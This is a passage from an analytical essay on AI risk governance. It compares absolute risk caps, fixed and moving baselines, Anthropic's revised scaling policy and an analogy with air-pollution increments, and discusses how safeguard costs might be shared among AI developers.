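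A rough estimate can also be enough, because the evaluator only has to know whether the total is above or below the cap. In the IAPS comparison, the estimated biological risk was at least a hundred times the loosest industrial limit, so the risk would still be over that limit even if the estimate were ten times too high. Cases are hard when the plausible range includes the cap, and setting a margin for uncertainty determines in advance how to treat them.

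For everyday decisions, measurable limits can stand in for probabilities. Campos and colleagues propose pairing a score on a test of dangerous capability with a standard that the safeguards must meet once a model reaches that score. If the safeguards fall short, the developer must stop development until they meet the standard.

In the same invented example, suppose each of the 20 groups has a 0.05% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with unrestricted use of the new model. To keep the total at about 3%, the average chance must stay at or below 0.15%, so the safeguards have to block at least 60% of the groups. If a stronger model raised the chance to 0.55%, the safeguards would have to block 80%. For an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, the developer would have to limit the capability itself. Evaluators can test a model's capability and its filters directly,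 without estimating the probability of a catastrophe each time.

Choosing the right test takes expert judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form the test. The answer depends on the experts, but they can give it before a company is waiting to release a particular model.

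These stand-ins still depend on an uncertain number of attempts. If 40 groups a year tried instead of 20, the same test scores and filters would allow a total of about 6%. Like the fixed per-model test, the stand-ins don't account for the number of models and users. A regulator that relied on them would need to recalculate them regularly, using evidence about attempted attacks, near misses and use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most companies currently disclose little about how people use their models, and incident reporting is largely voluntary.

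A binding cap would also give companies a reason to keep their risk estimates low. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work as one remedy. For a biological attack, different experts could separately estimate how much the model helps with forming the idea and with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the material. None of them would produce the overall figure used to decide whether to release the model. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

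Exceeding the cap could also have consequences other than refusal. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company may go ahead only after reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. A regulator that distrusted its risk estimates could start with a rule weaker than automatic refusal, under which exceeding the limit would lead to outside testing and allow the regulator to veto the release. Somebody other than the developer would still make the decision.

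### Reports and approvals without a ceiling

A company can publish its view of absolute risk without promising to keep the risk below any level. Anthropic does this in its July 2026 policy, which promises a risk report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must analyse "remaining absolute risk", which the policy defines as the risk left after the company's safeguards. The report must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

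Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This prevents it from citing a small marginal risk to avoid mentioning a large total risk.

If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

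The chief executive and the employee responsible for carrying out the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, must also explicitly approve the report. In the ten-release example, Anthropic could report before the sixth release that the total would reach 3.4%, call that high, explain that its model added only 0.4 points, and release the model with approval from the board and the Trust. It could do the same for the seventh. The policy contains no figure at which the board and the Trust would have to refuse, and Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk counts as high.

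The policy comes closer to an absolute cap in one situation. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This standard is absolute but has no numerical threshold, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company gave up its earlier, unconditional standard because it thought one developer could not keep total risk low by itself.

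The reports could still help someone else run a cap. A regulator that received similar reports from every developer would have much of the information needed for a joint estimate, if the companies defined harms and periods the same way. Outside scrutiny would make the reports more reliable, but Anthropic requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

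### A working example in air-quality permits

American air-pollution law already combines a dated baseline, a permitted increase and an overall limit. Its Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme covers places where the air still meets national standards. A company needs a permit before it starts building a large new source of pollution there, such as a power station.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, the baseline is generally the concentration of a pollutant in the air when the first complete permit application affecting the area arrives. The increment is the largest increase the law allows above that baseline. The national standard for the pollutant is a separate "ceiling" that the concentration may not exceed, even if some of the increment is left.

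Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Maintaining Good Air Quality Through the Increment Rules* (2022) lists yearly average increments of 20 micrograms per cubic metre for sulphur dioxide and 4 for the finest particles. Sulphur dioxide also has 24-hour and 3-hour increments, which limit short, dangerous peaks that a yearly average could miss. The statute generally lets the air exceed a short-term increment once a year (OpenJurist's copy of *42 USC 7473*).

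In a hypothetical case, the national ceiling for a pollutant is 60 and the increment is 20. An area with a baseline of 30 can rise to 50. An area with a baseline of 50 can rise only to 60, so it can use only half of its increment. The increment keeps clean areas from becoming polluted up to the ceiling, and the ceiling protects people in areas that started with dirtier air.

Unlike d in the two-part rule, the increment limits the combined increase since the baseline date, not the increase from each new source. In terms of the four release tests, the programme combines the fixed, cumulative test with a cap. Each new source must also install the best available control technology, which officials choose case by case after considering cost. A company therefore can't leave out affordable controls just because the area has room for more pollution. The equivalent for AI would be to require reasonable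 safeguards on every model, even when the total risk was well below the cap.

The programme's federal regulation, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, requires a state that finds an increment violated to revise its pollution plan within 60 days to correct the violation. If the federal agency makes the finding, the 60 days run from its notice to the state, and the agency can set a later date. No AI developer or regulator has a comparable duty for total risk.

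In *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, the law professor Stensvaag (2006) found that, in practice, officials rarely measured the baseline concentration or wrote it down. Congress had required applicants to collect air samples, normally for a year, and in 1979 a federal court ruled that the agency could not drop this requirement. Companies complained about the expense and delay, and the agency continued to prefer computer models. Stensvaag concluded that officials ran the programme to avoid setting baseline values, specifying ceilings or checking compliance by measuring the air.

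Officials could check the increment without a measured baseline because they needed only the sum of the changes since the baseline date. If new sources have added 18 since then, the area has used 18 of the 20 allowed, whatever the starting level was. A regulator could keep a similar account for AI by adding up the estimated risk from each release after an anchor date, without knowing the total risk on that date. To check a ceiling, however, the regulator would need to know the total risk. Errors in a running sum can also build up unnoticed. If ten estimates are each 0.1 points too low, the sum is one point too low. Pollution officials can discover such an error by sampling the air, but nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

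Each applicant uses up part of the increment. In an example from Nebraska's guide, a company applying in March 2000 to build a source of sulphur dioxide must count the changes in emissions from nearby large sources since January 1975 and from small ones since November 1977. Small sources usually do not have to check the increment when they build or expand, but what they add still leaves less of the increment for the next large one. Small AI models could likewise escape a cap that applied only to releases above a certain size.

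Suppose the increment is 20, the first factory adds 12 and the second adds 6. A third factory that would add 5 cannot get a permit as planned, even though it would pollute less than either of the others. It would have to cut its emissions to 2, or an existing factory would have to reduce its pollution, since the calculation also counts decreases. The third factory is in the same position as the sixth AI model, except that a factory can install a filter years after it opens, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make the copies that people have already downloaded any safer.

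## What fixed anchors ask of later developers

A cap can block a new model just because earlier models have already used up the risk the cap allows. A dated snapshot or a control group without AI cannot do this, because the evaluator judges each model as if it were the only release since the anchor date. The complaint that fixed anchors disadvantage later developers is therefore much stronger against a cap than against the other two.

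### Two equally capable models, two years apart

Suppose company A releases a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 25% to 60%. Two years later, company B finishes a model that does the same. Measured against people without AI, both models give an uplift of 35 percentage points, so both companies would need safeguards under a 20-point threshold. The two models' uplifts would also be equal if measured against a snapshot from before A's release. Under a moving baseline, B could compare its model with A's, report an uplift of zero and skip the safeguards.

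B's tests may cost more than A's did, because two years later B has to find people willing to work without AI, or rebuild tools that have since disappeared. If A kept good records and shared them, B might spend less. Under a cap, B also has to test its model in combination with A's, and needs an estimate of total risk that B cannot make alone.

The safeguards take continuing work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky describes what Anthropic needed to make its misuse filters hard to get around. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff helped customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decided who should get exemptions. Partners that offer the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Company B would face the same work,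 although it could start from methods that A had published.

How much risk company B's safeguards remove depends on what company A did. In an invented example, 20 groups attempt an attack each year. Each has a 0.05% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with help from either company's unfiltered model. Each company's filters would block the same 16 groups.

| Company A's model | Yearly risk if B has no filters | Yearly risk if B has filters | Risk that B's filters remove |
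|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with filters | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| Open-weight, usable by half the groups | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Open-weight, usable by all the groups | 6% | 6% | None |

A fixed baseline requires B to pay for the same filters in all three cases, even though the filters prevent no attacks in the third. They are essential in the first case, because without them every group that A had blocked could switch to B.

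The first case also slightly understates the risk, because two equally careful companies can leave more risk than one if their filters miss different groups. In that case, with each company's filters still stopping 80% of the groups, about 36% of the groups could get past at least one company's filters, and the yearly risk would be 2.8% instead of 2%.

### When arriving late carries a penalty

Under the per-model test, A and B have the same duty. If A released open weights without filters, B may feel that its own filters are wasted, but that is because A did not follow the rule. B would have the same complaint if the two companies had released their models on the same day.

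Suppose instead that total risk starts at 1% and is capped at 3%. A's release adds 1.6 percentage points, which leaves room for 0.4. If B's model has the same safeguards, whether total risk stays under the cap depends on how many of the people who would misuse B's model would otherwise have misused A's.

| Share who would otherwise have used A's model | Risk that B adds | Total | Reduction B must make |
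|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 points | 4.2% | 75% |
| Half | 0.8 points | 3.4% | 50% |
| All | None | 2.6% | None |

A cumulative limit of 2 points since the anchor date gives the same results. Only the risk that B adds counts against it, so the disadvantage of releasing later is smaller than it first appears, and it disappears if the two models are perfect substitutes. In the first row, though, A is allowed to add 1.6 points of risk and B only 0.4, solely because A came first. A first-come rule also encourages companies to release early, before others use up the limit, which could mean less testing.

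### Careful companies and careless rivals

The Frontier Model Forum raises a different objection, that static standards could put companies that follow them at a disadvantage to those that do not. It also warns that developers may be unable to sustain such standards without industry-wide or international rules. The disadvantage can affect the first company to release a model as easily as the last.

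The main case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The new policy dropped that commitment.

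Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. The total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

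The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and it expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments differ more for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that protects a model's weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of its critical development work and outside review of its risk reports, but it does not promise that level of security.

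Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic gave other reasons. Its evidence on biological risk was still inconclusive, so other companies and governments had little reason to act on it. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a company could not, on its own, reach the strictest security standard Anthropic had considered, which was meant to stop the most capable states.

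Karnofsky adds that any strict anchor can distort the measurement it depends on. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to pause for years, its staff have a reason to argue that the model has not crossed it.

Other executives shared the worry about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

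### Promises that depend on competitors

Three commitments in an appendix to Anthropic's policy depend on what its competitors do.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
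| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, and four of them can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic has no lead, so the first promise does not apply. The fifth competitor's carelessness alone keeps the second from applying. Only the third could still apply, and it does not require a delay. Under a fixed anchor, Anthropic's obligations would not depend on the fifth competitor's conduct.

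The promises also depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may not have, and the company acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgement. Karnofsky responds to the charge that these commitments are "vague and weak" by saying that they are meant to signal intentions and that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He argues that a promise to pause without proof of rivals' good conduct could force a damaging delay that nobody thinks wise. He still expects the commitments to help prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company takes a similar approach and shares its evidence, privately where necessary.

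The first two promises concern only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 2026 stock market filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though this was uncertain. The first promise also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it may already apply if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

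Outsiders can also disagree with the company about when its promises take effect. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Later that month, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. The pause concerns general release, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls it infeasible and undesirable to stop developing AI in *We Must Pace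 the Frontier, Part 2*. He hopes to make the company's new voluntary steps more formal over time, but on 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy.

The decision weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to restrain itself. It is too recent to show how much business Anthropic will lose, or whether its competitors will slow down too.

### Criticism of the change

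Much of the criticism concerns trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses whether Anthropic broke promises, and whether it benefited from people who had acted on those promises. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding, although a competitor clause had always made it conditional.

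Another commenter objected to dividing companies into cautious and incautious ones as if caution were a fixed trait. If a cautious developer speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one, it is no longer cautious. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's argument, which assumes that the cautious company will stay cautious after adapting to the race.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead will not have the same effect. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that in the political climate of early 2026 a unilateral pause would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals to recruit and raise money. He also believed that some companies close behind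 would treat a pause as an opportunity. Both sides are predicting how other people would react, and neither offers a past case as evidence.

The collective action problem is a good reason for Anthropic to retreat from promising expensive security that rivals can avoid, but it hardly justifies leaving out easy commitments that do not depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest two such commitments: a minimum level of staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, and a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. They still came to prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have carried out the old one. If Anthropic had used its competitor clause instead, it would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not.

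They also say that a company that sees regulation as the solution should campaign harder for it. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would limit how fast AI is developed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

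### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

A developer that judges its conduct against that of careless rivals also faces a moral objection. If a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has such poor security that it runs a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct does not become acceptable when its director learns that a second laboratory is just as careless. People seldom accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for putting lives at risk. An AI company that uses this excuse also makes it easier for its rivals to do the same, when they should all be agreeing on limits.

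The objection can also be put in numbers. Only about three to ten companies build the most advanced models, so one company's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third. If the total risk is intolerable, even a tenth of it may be intolerable too.

This calculation is too simple, because several companies can cause the same disaster. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and the first such system decides the outcome and has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one company, 86.4% with two and about 89.3% with three. The third company adds less than 3 points, much less than a third of the total. But as with the five interchangeable unsafe models, each company can make the excuse that it adds little risk, even though the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped.

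A better reply is that some companies believe they lower the risk rather than add a little to it. If they are right, R(S + m) − R(S) would be negative, and the comparison with the second virus laboratory would fail, because that laboratory does nothing to prevent the first one's leaks. Amodei makes this case for Anthropic. The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and it encourages new employees to tell the firms they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says those firms then take more interest in the practices. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

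If the claim is true, it answers the moral objection. But a company has strong incentives to believe it about itself, and outsiders cannot observe what would have happened without the company. The claim also does not justify weak safeguards on a particular model, because a company can do useful safety research and still filter dangerous requests.

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Published weights pose a risk that nobody can now avoid, but the maker of a closed model could still add filters. If Anthropic kept to this reading of "unavoidably", it could not treat all of its competitors' carelessness as part of the baseline.

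### Ways to share the burden

A company can report its results against both a fixed and a current baseline. Company B would report an uplift of 35 points over people without AI and zero over people using A's unfiltered model. The first figure shows that B's model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but the second suggests that they will achieve little while A's model stays available. If A later added effective filters, the second figure could rise to 35 almost immediately, and B would need its own safeguards at once. Reporting both figures shows a regulator when A's conduct is making B's filters ineffective, though it does not make those filters cheaper.

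Staying stricter than the weakest comparable developer is easier for a company than meeting a full fixed standard, but may achieve very little. If three companies' filters block 90%, 80% and 30% of attackers, a fourth could satisfy this rule by blocking 31%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers match the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to do the same. Much then depends on which company sets that baseline. Anthropic's third promise refers to the best protection available at similar cost, which here could mean blocking 90%. Such a rule spreads good safeguards and the cost of inventing them, provided the leading company explains how they work.

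Shared test results would help later developers most. One large trial could supply the control group, the tasks and the archived tools for several companies, each of which would add only a group using its own model. The company that pays for the first trial would be subsidising its competitors, so the companies should split the cost in advance. Safeguards are harder to share, because a detailed description can help attackers, but an outside reviewer with access to several companies could compare their safeguards without revealing one company's details to another. METR had similar access to Anthropic for its November review, when it saw a private version of the company's risk report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

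Small developers could have lighter duties. Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work and suggests that a developer could write one risk analysis for a whole category of models. Reducing paperwork and repeated tests is reasonable, but relaxing filters and security would be a mistake because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. If B has 50 employees, it could reuse A's control results and submit a shorter report. It should still have effective safeguards for a model that gives 35 points of uplift.

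When a cap is full, the fairest remedy is to tighten the rules on earlier models as well as new ones. In the example with a 3% cap, A and B would each add 1.6 points if they reached different people. If only B's developer has to adjust, it must remove 75% of the risk B would add. If both developers adjust, each has to cut its model's added risk by only about 38%, to 1 point. This would probably cost less overall, because the first improvements to a set of safeguards are often the cheapest. However, A's developer could no longer assume that the rules in force at A's release would last.

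### Why open weights limit the retroactive option

If A released open weights, it cannot make the cut to 1 point, because people who want the dangerous abilities will keep the copies they have. B would then have to make the whole 75% reduction or stay off the market.

Tse and colleagues say that if an open-weight model turns out after release to pose unacceptable risk, the response must come from the wider system of users, platforms and public defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check every sequence for dangerous ones. A could not withdraw its model, but a regulator could ask A to help pay for such measures.

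Acting before release is easier. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get from it after further training, and setting its capability threshold lower than a closed model's. They also favour releasing models in stages. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, went first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group through hosted access. Its developer published the full weights only after completing the safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have tightened the safeguards or stopped the release. A regulator enforcing a cap could also leave part of it unused after each open-weight release, in case the model proves more dangerous than it appeared in tests.

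### Dividing the allowance

A regulator could divide the room under a cap in advance instead of giving it to whoever comes first. With 2 points available, it might allocate 1.5 to current developers and keep 0.5 for new ones. It would have to guess how many new companies will appear, and the reserve would block some useful releases in the meantime. An auction would avoid the need to guess but favour the richest companies. Permits that expire after two years would let A and B apply again on equal terms, but this would work only for closed models.

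Moving the baseline to a later date would also make room for B, but it would remove the protection the limit was meant to give. If the rule allows an increase of 2 percentage points above a starting risk of 1%, setting a new baseline once the total has reached 3% would let it rise to 5%.

A division of the allowance will hold only if it covers every developer that can use the allowance up. Anthropic suggests that companies could voluntarily let auditors and standards bodies hold them to shared rules until governments act, and Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety. Without wide participation, participating companies would bear the burden of keeping room under the cap, and a company outside the scheme could use up that room with a single release.
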